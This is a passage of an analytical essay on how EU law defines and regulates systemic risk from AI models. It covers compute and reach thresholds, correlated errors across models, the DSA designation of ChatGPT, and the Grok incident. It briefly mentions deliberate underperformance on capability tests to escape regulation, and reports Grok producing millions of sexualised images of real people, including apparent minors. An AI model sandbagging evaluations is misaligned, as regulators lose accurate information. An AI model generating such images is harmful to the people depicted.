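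Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The Commission seems not to have published a list yet, or any decision to designate a model. The class may still contain models, because providers may have notified the Commission privately, and a model above the threshold is in the class without any designation.

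The lack of a list is mostly a problem for outsiders. A hospital that wants to know whether its supplier's model is classified as posing systemic risk has to ask the supplier or guess from unofficial estimates of training compute.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these providers on 2 August 2026. It can demand information and access to a model, require measures to reduce risk, and order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. The AI Office intends to keep using technical discussions with providers as its first step.

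These powers may not be enough to make providers' assessments comparable. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that providers still partly decide for themselves what counts as a frontier model, what "safe" means and when to stop testing. Two providers could truthfully report that their models passed, even though one stopped testing much earlier. Martino Lena proposes a public scheme that would make such choices visible without dictating them.

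### Why the duties begin before anyone knows the uses

A model's provider has information nobody else has, such as what was in the training data and what the model did in early tests. The recruitment agency can only send the finished model questions and look at the answers. This is one reason for lawmakers not to wait to see how people use each model and then regulate only the dangerous uses.

The provider can also fix a problem once for everybody. Suppose 2,000 companies build products on a model that readily helps with cyberattacks. If each spent €5,000 testing for this, the total would be €10 million, and some would still test badly. The provider could instead spend €1 million on a much better test and correct the model before any of the products existed.

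Timing matters most when the provider publishes the model's parameters, because a recall order can't retrieve copies that people have already downloaded. The Act exempts many open-source models from some documentation duties, but the exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk.

Early assessment is limited because nobody can foresee everything a model will do. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111* page acknowledges that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better once it is on the market. Users will find abilities that the provider never tested, and other companies will connect the model to new tools. The duty to report serious incidents can help, but only after something has gone wrong.

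Early duties are therefore easiest to justify for capabilities that are dangerous in many settings and hard to contain after release. They are much less useful for predicting whether a benefits agency will have a good appeals office, which the provider can't know and the rules for high-risk systems deal with better.

### Compute as a substitute for capability

Compute is useful as a test because providers can estimate it before they train a model, and it is harder to manipulate than a benchmark score. But compute is only an input, and two models trained with the same amount can differ in ability because one had better data or a more efficient design.

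A small model can also learn from the outputs of a much stronger one. Since the stronger model's training does not count toward the threshold, the small model could gain some advanced abilities and stay well below it. Training compute also excludes the compute a model uses later, when it works on a task. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) acknowledges that models below the threshold may pose systemic risks through reach, scalability or scaffolding, which is software that helps a model plan and use tools.

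The alternative is to test capabilities directly. Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to do this in one of six outside studies for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service. These studies are advice and do not represent the Commission's position.

Their method has three steps:

1. Give each model a varied set of benchmarks, covering subjects such as science, mathematics and programming.
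2. Combine the scores into one measure of general capability. The weights come from principal components analysis, a statistical technique that finds the combinations of scores that best capture the differences between models.
3. Compare the result with a cut-off based on a reference model, which the regulator chooses.

The third step is a policy decision as well as a technical one, because a weaker reference model would put more companies in the class. The researchers also recommend updating the method every six months, because a benchmark can't show which model is the most advanced once most models get nearly every question right.

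Companies normally try to do well on benchmarks, but a company that wants to avoid the systemic-risk classification has a reason to do badly, so the researchers include measures against deliberate underperformance. Because of this risk, compute is still useful as a first filter. A regulator could keep it as the trigger for notification and use tests to decide disputed cases.

### Capable models with narrow uses

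The second main objection is that a very capable model may be used only for routine work. Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10^25 operations and uses it only in a product that translates repair manuals. The model could write software or explain chemistry, but customers can only upload a manual and download the translation. The company still has all the duties of a systemic-risk provider, because the presumption applies to the model and not the product.

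Under the Commission's guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that meets these criteria may still not count as general-purpose if it can do only narrow tasks. The guidelines give the example of a model that only writes song lyrics.

The distinction between narrow ability and narrow use is defensible. The translation company could start selling direct access to its model next week, or someone could steal the model. A song-lyrics model would not become much more dangerous if either happened to it.

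Still, a company that keeps a capable model inside one closed product creates less risk than one that offers it to everybody, so treating the two the same way would be wasteful. The translation company should have to prove that it protects the model from theft, but it may not need to spend as much on studying how millions of chatbot users could misuse it. Adjusting the depth of the assessment would make more sense than exempting the model, since an exemption would end the duty to protect it.

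### What 10,000 business users would prove

Annex XIII presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market due to its reach if at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU have access to it. This presumption is weaker than the one for compute because it only means that the model meets criterion (f), and the Commission must still decide whether to designate the model as posing systemic risk.

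The wording is also broad. The provider only needs to have made the model available to 10,000 business users, so a model in a large cloud company's catalogue might meet the test even if hardly anyone chose it. That threshold is a tiny share of the EU's tens of millions of businesses. If the Commission designated every model that met the test, the class could contain many unremarkable products.

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a JRC study, examines how the Commission could use reach more carefully. It focuses on biases that shape what people read and believe. For example, a model might consistently argue against regulating AI, reinforce gender stereotypes in stories or describe the world from an American point of view. Each conversation has a small effect, but these effects could add up over the enormous number of conversations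 a popular model has.

Suppose a model's political bias changes the vote of one user in 1,000. With 50,000 users, it would change 50 votes, which would almost never affect the result. With 50 million users, the same bias would change 50,000 votes and could decide a close referendum. A model could have this effect without frontier capabilities, as long as it was good enough that people kept using it.

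Röttger and colleagues think such harms are almost certainly happening already, but that reach alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe. The first claim is plausible, although they argue from a mechanism and do not measure any change in users' beliefs. People also get information from friends, newspapers and other models, which could weaken or strengthen the effect.

The second condition in Article 51 supports using a model's reach as a criterion, because it allows designation for an equivalent "impact". But the Act also ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities, so the provider of a popular but mediocre model could argue that it has no duty to reduce political bias. Röttger and colleagues conclude only that using reach is legally feasible. They leave it to policymakers to decide whether doing so would distract from more severe risks, burden more companies or stretch the regulator's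 expertise too far.

### How the JRC study would count users

Röttger and colleagues define reach as the number of people who directly interact with a model. They propose three monthly counts for each model:

- registered users who send more than a set number of requests through an app or website
- unique internet addresses that do so without registering
- users who do so through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model

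The minimum number of requests should be higher than one, to exclude people who try the model only once, but low enough to include casual users.

Counting only API customers can greatly understate how many people use a model. If a model has 300 API customers, and one of them runs a chat app with four million monthly users, the API host would report only 300 users. Under the proposal, the app company would also report its four million, and the regulator would add the figures. This counts a few people twice, but that error is small compared with leaving out four million users.

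The study rejects data sources that are easier to use. Downloads and social media mentions measure popularity, not use, and companies can manipulate some of these figures. Surveys are a problem because most people don't know which version of a model their chatbot uses. The Commission now treats all versions from one training run as the same model, so it would probably have to count their users together. Otherwise a provider could split a large audience among several versions.

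The proposal needs two thresholds. The reporting threshold determines which companies must submit figures. Röttger and colleagues expect it to be thousands of users and to cover hundreds of companies. The trigger threshold determines when a model's reach starts to count in its classification, and would probably be in the millions. Since nobody knows the current figures, companies would report for several months before the regulator set the thresholds.

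This calibration is sensible, but the legal basis for collecting the data is doubtful. The researchers use "provider" for anyone who makes a model available to users, including the company with the chat app. The Act defines the term more narrowly, and its rules for general-purpose models apply only to providers in that sense. The study leaves open whether the Act allows a reporting duty that covers the wider group.

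Counting only direct users also excludes many of the people a model can harm. If 50 recruiters use a tool to rank 100,000 applicants, its reach is 50. Röttger and colleagues exclude indirect exposure because otherwise almost every internet user would count. That is a fair reason to leave out people who have only seen an AI-generated picture, but a weaker one for leaving out people a system makes important decisions about.

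The study also sets aside models in critical contexts, such as infrastructure, health care and finance. A model with 40 users could cause enormous harm if all 40 worked in electricity control rooms, but it would have almost no reach under the proposed counts. The rules for high-risk systems might cover the product, but only if it is a safety component.

### Adding safety benchmarks to capability tests

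*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), another JRC study, points out that a more capable model is not always more dangerous. A model may be below the frontier in general reasoning but unusually likely to help with cyberattacks when asked. Vanschoren proposes combining capability tests with safety benchmarks, which test how readily a model produces harmful outputs or behaviour.

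To limit costs, the tests would have two tiers. All general-purpose models would take cheap capability tests and short checks for manipulation and loss of control. Two groups would then take more expensive tests for specific dangers, such as help with biological weapons: models that exceeded a capability threshold, and models of any capability intended for high-risk fields, including medical diagnosis and critical infrastructure. The second group includes some of the models that the reach study leaves out, if someone knows about the intended use in advance.

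Vanschoren's "dual trigger" can be read in two ways, because the study doesn't clearly say whether a model must meet both triggers or only one. The difference is considerable:

| Model | Current law | Both triggers required | Either trigger enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very capable, safe in tests | In the class | Outside | In the class |
| Very capable, harmful in tests | In the class | In the class | In the class |
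| Less capable, harmful in tests | Outside unless designated | Outside | In the class |
| Less capable, safe in tests | Outside unless designated | Outside | Outside |

Requiring both a high-impact capability and a harmful tendency would let a very capable model leave the systemic-risk class by passing safety tests. This conflicts with the Commission's view that safeguards don't change a model's class, and a user might later undo the model's safety training. Accepting either one fits better with Vanschoren's argument that weaker models can be dangerous. But current law only partly supports this approach, because a harmful tendency alone isn't a high-impact capability. The Commission would have to show that the model's capabilities or impact were equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

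Safety benchmarks are also not yet reliable enough to determine a model's legal class by themselves. According to Vanschoren, tests for cyberattacks are fairly mature, while those for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. Many models fail more than 10% of the time on AILuminate, a benchmark that covers 12 kinds of hazard. This result is a useful warning, but the prompts are designed to provoke failures, so it doesn't measure how often models fail in ordinary use. Vanschoren therefore wants experts to supplement benchmarks by attacking models, and regulators to replace tests as they become outdated.

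### The case for designating ESM3

ESM3 is a model that designs proteins. A researcher gives it part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and it predicts the rest. This can help scientists develop medicines and vaccines, but it might also help someone develop a biological weapon. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) argues that ESM3's provider should have to assess and reduce that risk.

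Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from the first intention to the release of the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. If the chances of success at each step were independent, and the model raised four of them from 20% to 30%, the overall chance would increase about fivefold. That chance could still be tiny, because an attacker also needs materials, a laboratory and a way to avoid detection. They acknowledge that their ratings are subjective and untested. Other researchers they cite doubt that current biological tools add much to the real danger.

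ESM3 has three sizes, with 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters. Anyone can download the smallest, while the provider filters requests to the other two. Qureshi and colleagues report that training the smallest took 1.07 × 10^24 operations, about a tenth of the threshold for systemic risk, but that figure probably belongs to the largest. With the 771 billion training tokens they report, the rule of thumb gives about 6.5 × 10^21 operations for the smallest and 4.5 × 10^23 for the largest. If the reported figure does belong to the largest, the smallest version, which worries them most, is also below the 10^23 guideline for general-purpose models.

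The main legal obstacle to classifying ESM3 as a model with systemic risk is that it may not be a general-purpose model. It performs many tasks, but all of them concern proteins, and it doesn't use human language. The Commission's guidelines count language as a sign of generality and exclude models trained specifically to model physical systems. Compute is a lesser obstacle, because the Commission can designate a general-purpose model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations.

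On the other side, the guidelines aren't binding, and the Act doesn't define "significant generality". Recital 98 suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters and broad training on a large amount of data should count as general. Annex XIII mentions biological sequences as a type of input and output, which suggests that lawmakers were thinking about biology. But a general-purpose model could process biological sequences along with text, so this doesn't prove that they meant to include models that process nothing else.

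| Step | What the law allows now | What Qureshi and colleagues recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Treat ESM3 as general-purpose | Possible but doubtful; only the EU's Court of Justice could settle it | Accept a wide range of tasks within biology as "generality", and revise the guidelines |
| Put it in the systemic-risk class | The Commission may designate it if it is general-purpose, but doesn't have to | Designate it |
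| Regulate it if it is not general-purpose | Not possible under Article 51 | Amend Article 51, or use export controls and biotechnology law |

The case for regulating dangerous biological models is stronger than the case that the current law already covers ESM3. To designate ESM3 as a model with systemic risk, the Commission would have to find that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Qureshi and colleagues show that ESM3 may help with some dangerous tasks, but this doesn't quite establish that equivalence. Amending the law would take much longer than designating ESM3, but an amendment would be less likely to fail in court and would cover similar models that are even narrower than ESM3.

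Designating ESM3 would also have little immediate effect. Providers of general-purpose models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and ESM3 came out in 2024. Its provider could then restrict access to the larger versions, but people who had already downloaded the smallest one would keep their copies.

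## How shared dependence turns local failures into systemic ones

The EU judges systemic risk one AI model at a time, mostly by what the model can do. In finance, where the term comes from, regulators care at least as much about the connections between institutions. One bank can fail with little effect beyond its owners and creditors, but if several ordinary banks fail in the same week, businesses across the country may be unable to pay their staff.

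### What systemic risk means in finance

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) traces how the meaning of systemic risk developed in finance. In the bank runs of the 1930s, local failures set off others throughout the banking system. One of the most cited definitions therefore describes systemic risk as the breakdown of a whole system and not only of its parts. After the 2008 crisis, the legal scholar Schwarcz put more emphasis on losses that pass along a chain of institutions or markets.

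Losses can also hit many banks at once without spreading from one to another. If a hundred banks have all invested in the same kind of mortgage, a fall in house prices hurts all of them, even if they have never lent each other money. Organisations that rely on the same AI model share a similar exposure.

Bank regulators score how much damage a large bank's failure could do. The method of the Basel Committee, an international group of central banks and supervisors, gives five categories equal weight. The last column of the table lists what a similar score for an AI model might measure.

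| Category | What regulators measure at a bank | Possible equivalent for an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Total loans, investments and other exposures | Number of users or tasks |
| Interconnectedness | Money it owes to, and is owed by, other financial institutions | Number of products and other AI systems that depend on it |
| Substitutability | Its share of payments and similar services | How long customers would need to switch to another model |
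| Complexity | Derivatives and assets that are hard to value | How hard it is to find out which products contain it |
| Cross-border activity | Claims and debts in other countries | Number of countries where organisations rely on it |

In each of five categories, regulators calculate a bank's share of the total for a large sample of banks, then average the five shares. A bank with shares of 6%, 5%, 4%, 3% and 2% would score 4%. Banks that score at least 1.3% count as globally important and must hold extra capital to absorb losses. Size makes up only a fifth of the score, whereas the EU's reach criterion for AI models measures almost only size.

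A score like this still doesn't account for the circumstances in which a bank fails. In 2009 the International Monetary Fund, the Bank for International Settlements and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, published joint guidance on systemic importance. They treated it as varying with economic conditions and called for judgement as well as indicators. In a calm year, other banks can take over the customers of a failed medium-sized bank. In a crisis, the same failure can frighten depositors at other banks, because they don't know which bank will fail next.

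An AI model that answers questions about tax forms matters much more in the week when tax returns are due. It also matters more if the tax office no longer employs enough people to answer the phone.

### Fifty agencies with one model

Shared dependence matters even when it doesn't make failure more common. Suppose fifty agencies pay benefits, and each has a 2% chance each year of an AI failure bad enough to stop its payments. In one case, the agencies use different systems that fail independently. In the other, they all use one model, which either works everywhere or fails everywhere.

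| | Fifty independent systems | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures a year | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of a year with no failures | 36% | 98% |
| Chance of five or more failures | 0.3% | 2% |
| Chance that all fifty fail | About 1 in 10^85 | 2% |

An agency that assesses only its own risk would find no difference, because its chance of failure is 2% in both cases. The average number of failures is also the same. But fifty failures at once can do far more than fifty times the damage of one, because emergency help that can cover a few agencies can't cover all fifty.

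Suppose a separate emergency office can take over payments for up to four agencies whose systems fail. With independent systems, an average of about 0.004 agencies a year are left without help. With the shared model, the average is 0.92, because each failure leaves 46 agencies without help. That is about 245 times as many, even though the systems are equally reliable.

The shared model would also look safer for a long time. It would have an 82% chance of going ten years without a failure, while fifty independent systems would almost certainly have several between them. A minister who compared their records would probably choose the shared model, even though it is more dangerous.

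Sharing also has advantages, since one good test or correction can serve all fifty agencies. If this reduced the shared model's yearly chance of failure from 2% to 0.5%, it would fail only a quarter as often on average. The average number of agencies without help would fall to 0.23, still about 60 times as high as with independent systems. Whether sharing is the better choice depends on how bad a nationwide stop in payments would be.

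The agencies could also keep the shared model and make simultaneous failure less likely. For example, they could install each update at five agencies first and wait two weeks before installing it at the others. This would catch many faulty updates, but it wouldn't help if the supplier went bankrupt or an attacker found a flaw that was in every version.

Another option is to use two models, with 25 agencies on each. If the models fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same year is 0.04%. If their failures have a correlation of 0.5, the chance is about 1%, so a second supplier under a separate contract gives much less protection than it appears to.

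### Whether different models make different mistakes

Companies train language models on much of the same text and often with similar methods, so models from different suppliers may make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this with answers from more than 350 models. One of their datasets had 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices among them would have matched a third of the time.

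Models from the same developer made more similar mistakes. Pairs of more accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after the researchers accounted for shared developers and designs. An organisation that replaces its two mediocre models with the best ones from two rival companies may therefore get fewer errors, but more of them may coincide.

Shared errors also affect organisations that use one model to check another. When Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers, the graders overrated less accurate models because they marked a wrong answer as right if they would have given it themselves. A benefits agency that replaced its human checkers with a second model might therefore catch fewer errors than it expected.

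The researchers also simulated a job market in which every firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank real CVs, about 20% got none. If all the firms used the same model and job description, 75% would get none.

Part of this exclusion may be legitimate, because 20 good recruiters would also tend to reject the same unqualified people. Random ranking therefore doesn't represent a fair market well. Kim and colleagues also cite Peng and Garg's argument that a shared model can benefit applicants on average, because firms still hire about as many people and applicants with several offers can choose the job they prefer. But according to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Peng and Garg also found that a shared model makes outcomes more variable, especially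 for high-risk individuals. Applicants could therefore benefit on average even if every firm rejects some of them for the same mistaken reason.

Forecasting also benefits from independent errors, because averaging many people's guesses works best when their mistakes cancel out. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro concludes that the three models are effectively a single source with some noise.

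This number is weaker evidence than it seems. Spiro calculates an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The outcome is the same for every model, so the errors will correlate even if the forecasts have nothing in common. If half of the events happened, two people who picked random numbers between 10% and 90% would have errors with a correlation of about 0.82. A better sign of a shared fault is that all three models overestimated the chance of events, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The models were from the GPT-4o generation, so the result may not hold for those of late 2026.

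Spiro also checked whether the models' biases had spread to human forecasters after ChatGPT's launch in 2022, and found no clear effect. But the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size observed, and it covered users of a forecasting website who were much more accurate than the models. People with less practice may be more willing to copy a chatbot's answer.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that any claim that models agree too much depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions one compares. Suppose a question has one tempting wrong answer and two absurd ones. If two models that had never shared any data both answered wrongly, they would probably both choose the tempting answer. Assuming that they choose among the wrong answers at random, and so match one third of the time, would therefore exaggerate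 their dependence.

The evidence is still strong enough that an agency shouldn't assume two suppliers will fail independently. It could run both models on a few thousand of its own old cases and count how often they make the same mistake. That test wouldn't show whether both suppliers rent their computers from the same cloud company. If they do, a failure at that company could take both products offline, even if the models are very different.

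### AI and the weak points of the financial system

*Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025) examines how AI could worsen existing weaknesses in the financial system. It is a report for the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors risks to the financial system as a whole. The report identifies five main sources of systemic risk in finance: liquidity mismatches, common exposures, interconnectedness, leverage (investing with borrowed money) and a lack of substitutes. A liquidity mismatch arises, for example, when a bank has lent money for 20 years but its depositors can withdraw theirs today.

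They then identify five features of AI that could amplify these risks:

- a few companies dominate the market, and new ones find it hard to enter
- many institutions use similar models
- AI is difficult to monitor
- people rely on it too much or trust it too readily
- it works very quickly

These features are most worrying when combined with the old weaknesses. Suppose ten investment funds use similar models, and all ten models recommend selling the same bonds after bad news. The price falls, and funds that invested borrowed money have to sell more to repay their lenders. Human traders can start the same spiral, but they may disagree about the news or take an hour to discuss it, while funds using similar models might finish selling before a supervisor notices.

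None of this requires the models to be at the frontier of AI or to make an obvious mistake. Each fund's decision to sell could be reasonable by itself. A test of a single model would probably find nothing wrong, because the damage comes from what the funds do together.

Cecchetti and colleagues recommend competition and consumer protection policies along with adjustments to financial regulation and supervision. This combination makes sense because a bank supervisor can require a bank to have a backup supplier but can't add suppliers to a market that has only three. They show how AI could amplify a crisis but don't estimate how likely such a crisis is.

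### Four criteria and four levels

Hacker and colleagues want a similar approach for AI in general. They compare definitions of systemic risk from finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems, and derive four criteria:

- **Scale and scope:** the harm affects a large part of a system.
- **Collective harm:** the damage can be worse than the sum of individual injuries, as when people stop trusting the courts.
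- **Irreversibility:** the harm may be hard or impossible to undo.
- **Complexity:** connections between parts allow failures to spread in ways that nobody can fully predict.

They also distinguish four levels at which such risks can arise.

| Level | How the harm becomes systemic | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | Many organisations adopt the same model | A biased language model affects hiring, lending and content moderation |
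| Several models | Separate models fail in connected or synchronised ways | Institutions with similarly trained models make the same trades during a market panic |
| Model and platform | A large platform spreads or amplifies what the model produces | A chatbot posts sexualised images on a social network |
| Model and institution | An institution builds the model into important decisions | Predictive policing repeats old biases in where officers patrol |

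The fifty agencies sharing one model would be at the single-model level. The halt in payments would meet the scale criterion, and perhaps the collective harm criterion if claimants lost faith in the state. The harm would be mostly reversible if the agencies paid everyone a week later, but not for a claimant who had already been evicted. The paper doesn't specify how many criteria a risk must meet or how much harm is enough, so two regulators could disagree about this case.

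Hacker and colleagues apply their framework to three risks and compare the results with the EU's AI Act and its Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms and search engines.

| Risk | Digital Services Act | AI Act's rules for general-purpose models | Their framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination at scale | Covered explicitly | Covered in their view, though the evidence is mixed | Systemic |
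| Hallucinations, meaning false or misleading output | Covered on very large platforms and search engines if they affect elections or people's rights | Hard to cover | Systemic if they damage public information on a large scale |
| Environmental damage | Covered by implication | Covered in their view | Systemic |

Hallucinations are difficult to classify as a systemic risk under the AI Act because such a risk must be "specific to" high-impact capabilities, which only the most advanced models have. Hallucinations generally become less common as models improve. In one study the paper cites, 40% of GPT-3.5's academic references were false, compared with 29% of GPT-4's. Both models are now very old, but the direction matters more than the figures. Depending on the situation, a more advanced model might still do more harm by inventing facts more convincingly.

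The evidence on discrimination is less clear. Training can reduce open prejudice in larger models, but subtler bias seems to increase with size in some model families. Hacker and colleagues also argue that the most advanced models are used more widely, so their biases do more damage. This is a sensible point about exposure, but it doesn't show that the bias is specific to advanced capabilities, because a less advanced model with as many users could do the same damage.

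The environmental case is the least convincing of the three. Advanced models tend to use more electricity and water, but the harm comes from the computing, not from what the models can do. A model that could barely write a sentence would harm the climate just as much if it used the same amount of electricity. Climate change is a systemic problem, but this definition is probably not the right tool for dealing with it.

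### The cost of a wider definition

Hacker and colleagues consider three ways to read "specific to" in the AI Act. The first covers only categories of risk that are unique to the most advanced models, which rules out almost everything, since older models can also help with cyberattacks, for example. The second covers risks from any capability that advanced models have, including ordinary writing, so almost any risk could qualify. They reluctantly favour the third, an intermediate reading under which a risk qualifies if it is significantly greater with the most advanced models.

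Suppose an old model raises an attacker's chance of success from 1% to 2%, and a new one raises it to 10%. Under this reading, the new model's risk is specific to its advanced capabilities. Oddly, it would not be if the old model also raised the chance to 10%, even though the public would then be in more danger.

The standard rises as the technology advances, so a model can also leave the class without becoming any safer. Hacker and colleagues call this a "moving target problem".

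They would remove the restriction to the most advanced models and the requirement for a significant impact on the EU market. Until the law changes, they want official guidance to explain that such an impact includes damage to fundamental rights, not only economic losses. They also want companies to assess AI and platform risks together and to consider collective harms such as discrimination and misinformation.

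The best argument against these changes is that a wider definition would be much harder to administer. A company can estimate its training compute in advance, but it can't predict whether its model will erode trust in public information. If trust did decline, its lawyers could argue for years about whether the model, a rival's model or the newspapers caused it. This uncertainty would be especially expensive for small companies. Regulators with limited staff might also spend less time on the few models that could help someone cause a catastrophe.

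Hacker and colleagues largely accept this point. They would allow lawmakers to limit the duties with clear thresholds, such as training compute, benchmark scores or company size. They object only to the claim that models below a threshold can't pose systemic risk. In their view, the law should define the risk first and then state openly that it regulates only some of the models that create it.

This would make the law more accurate and require providers above the threshold to examine more kinds of harm. But it might not help the fifty agencies. If they all relied on a cheap model below the threshold, the law would recognise the risk but require no one to reduce it. In that case, a simpler remedy would be for the government to keep a register of which agencies depend on which models, and to require a backup plan when too many depend on the same one.

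### Platforms with 45 million users

Under the DSA, the European Commission can designate a platform or search engine as "very large" if it has at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, regardless of how advanced its technology is. The provider must then assess and reduce systemic risks from the design and use of the service. The law doesn't define these risks but lists four groups: illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to public debate, elections and public security; and harm to health, minors and well-being, including gender-based violence.

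Hacker and colleagues think the DSA identifies systemic risk better than the newer AI Act, because a large service stays covered even when it is old. Other scholars they cite are less happy with the open-ended list of systemic risks, because what counts as one can depend on political pressure and on companies' negotiations with the regulator.

The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) reported on 31 August that the European Commission had designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. It was the first AI chatbot to be designated, and OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million average monthly users of its search function in the EU, more than three times the threshold, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A “Very Large Online Search Engine” In The EU*. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*,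 a law firm's summary, gives January 2027 as the deadline for compliance, so in early December 2026 OpenAI does not yet have to meet the duties that come with designation.

The search engine category is a slightly awkward fit for a chatbot. Before the designation decision, a Commission source told Agence Europe (*ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform*) that ChatGPT resembles a search engine because it can direct people to websites. The source added that the conclusion would have been different if OpenAI had built ChatGPT into a social network. Many people use ChatGPT to write letters or discuss their problems without searching for anything, and it isn't clear how far the new duties will extend to those conversations. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect the Commission to resolve many such questions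 through its supervision over the following months.

Like the reach criterion for models, this threshold leaves out people a system affects indirectly. If each of the fifty agencies had 200 employees who used the shared model, it would have only 10,000 users, but millions of claimants could lose their payments on the same day.

The AI Act and the Digital Services Act (DSA) overlap when a very large platform contains an AI model. Recital 118 of the AI Act presumes that a provider has met the corresponding AI Act duties by managing its risks under the DSA, unless significant risks emerge that the DSA doesn't cover. This avoids duplicate paperwork but works only if the platform assesses the AI.

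### Grok on X

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, which has had the same parent company as the social network X since March 2025. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), a report on an investigation under Canadian privacy law, describes three ways to use Grok: through a separate app or website, through a private chatbot inside X, or by mentioning the account @Grok in a public conversation. @Grok posts its answers publicly, whereas other people can see results from the first two only if the user shares them.

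In July 2025, xAI gave all three versions a better image model, which was good at preserving people's faces when editing photographs. On 23 and 24 December, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X. Over the following days, users increasingly asked @Grok to undress people in photographs or put them in sexual poses.

*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that @Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, about fourteen times the 311,762 it had posted in the previous nine days. The surge began when Elon Musk, who controls both companies, posted a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. The new button, the publicity and the public replies are more likely causes than a new capability, because the image model was already five months old.

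Estimates of the harm differ because researchers counted different things:

| Source | Images examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | 525,000 from 1 to 7 January | At least 41% sexualised women, or 1.8 million of the 4.4 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group | Random sample of 20,000 from 29 December to 8 January | About 65% sexualised men, women or children, or roughly 3 million |

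The campaign group also estimated that Grok had made more than 23,000 sexualised images of children. It extrapolated this from 101 such images in its sample, so sampling error alone means the true figure could be from about 19,000 to 28,000. In a separate analysis of over 20,000 images, AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found that 53% contained people in minimal clothing and 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. An AI model estimated the ages, and such estimates are uncertain for people close to 18.

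Tools for making such images existed long before Grok, but users had to look for them. On X, anybody could make one with a short reply, and the victim's friends and colleagues could see it immediately. Hacker and colleagues call the case a nearly perfect example of risk at the level of model and platform. It clearly meets their criterion of scale, and the harm is partly irreversible because X can delete posts but not the copies people have saved.

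The Canadian investigation shows how a company can miss this kind of risk. xAI had assessed the privacy effects of Grok in general but not of @Grok. It argued that @Grok processed no new data and only offered another way to use existing services. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada disagreed, because an image that everyone in a conversation can see affects privacy differently from one that only the user can see. xAI had also rated the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk and had not considered that large numbers of users might make them.

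The Commissioner concluded on 11 June 2026 that both companies had broken Canadian privacy law. They had no process for getting the consent of the people in the images, and they took more than ten days to introduce the main technical restrictions. The companies rejected these conclusions and argued that users are primarily responsible for what they generate. They added more safeguards and agreed to annual outside audits, but refused to suspend the image tool. The Commissioner considered the matter unresolved because the companies had not shown that the safeguards worked.

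The European Commission opened a case against X under the DSA, according to its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (26 January 2026). It is investigating whether X assessed the risks of Grok's features before adding them, and said that these risks "seem to have materialised". heise online's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X* explains that the Commission had no direct way to act against Grok under the AI Act at the time, so it relied on Grok's connection to X.

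Other authorities have acted. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation in January, and by 14 October it was deciding whether X had broken the law (The News International, *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*, 2026). Virginia and Oregon sued X and SpaceX in November (Barmann, *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*, 2026). The states accuse the companies of harming consumers by avoiding safeguards when they designed and launched Grok (AsiaOne, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images*, 2026). Courts have not yet ruled on that claim.

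The EU case was still open on 3 December, when Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, reported that X had not assessed Grok in any of its three annual risk reports and had classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk in one of them. Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X or a related system, and wants the Commission to stop platforms from leaving out integrated services. Without such a rule, the presumption in Recital 118 could excuse a provider from assessing a model under the AI Act because of a DSA report that does not cover it.

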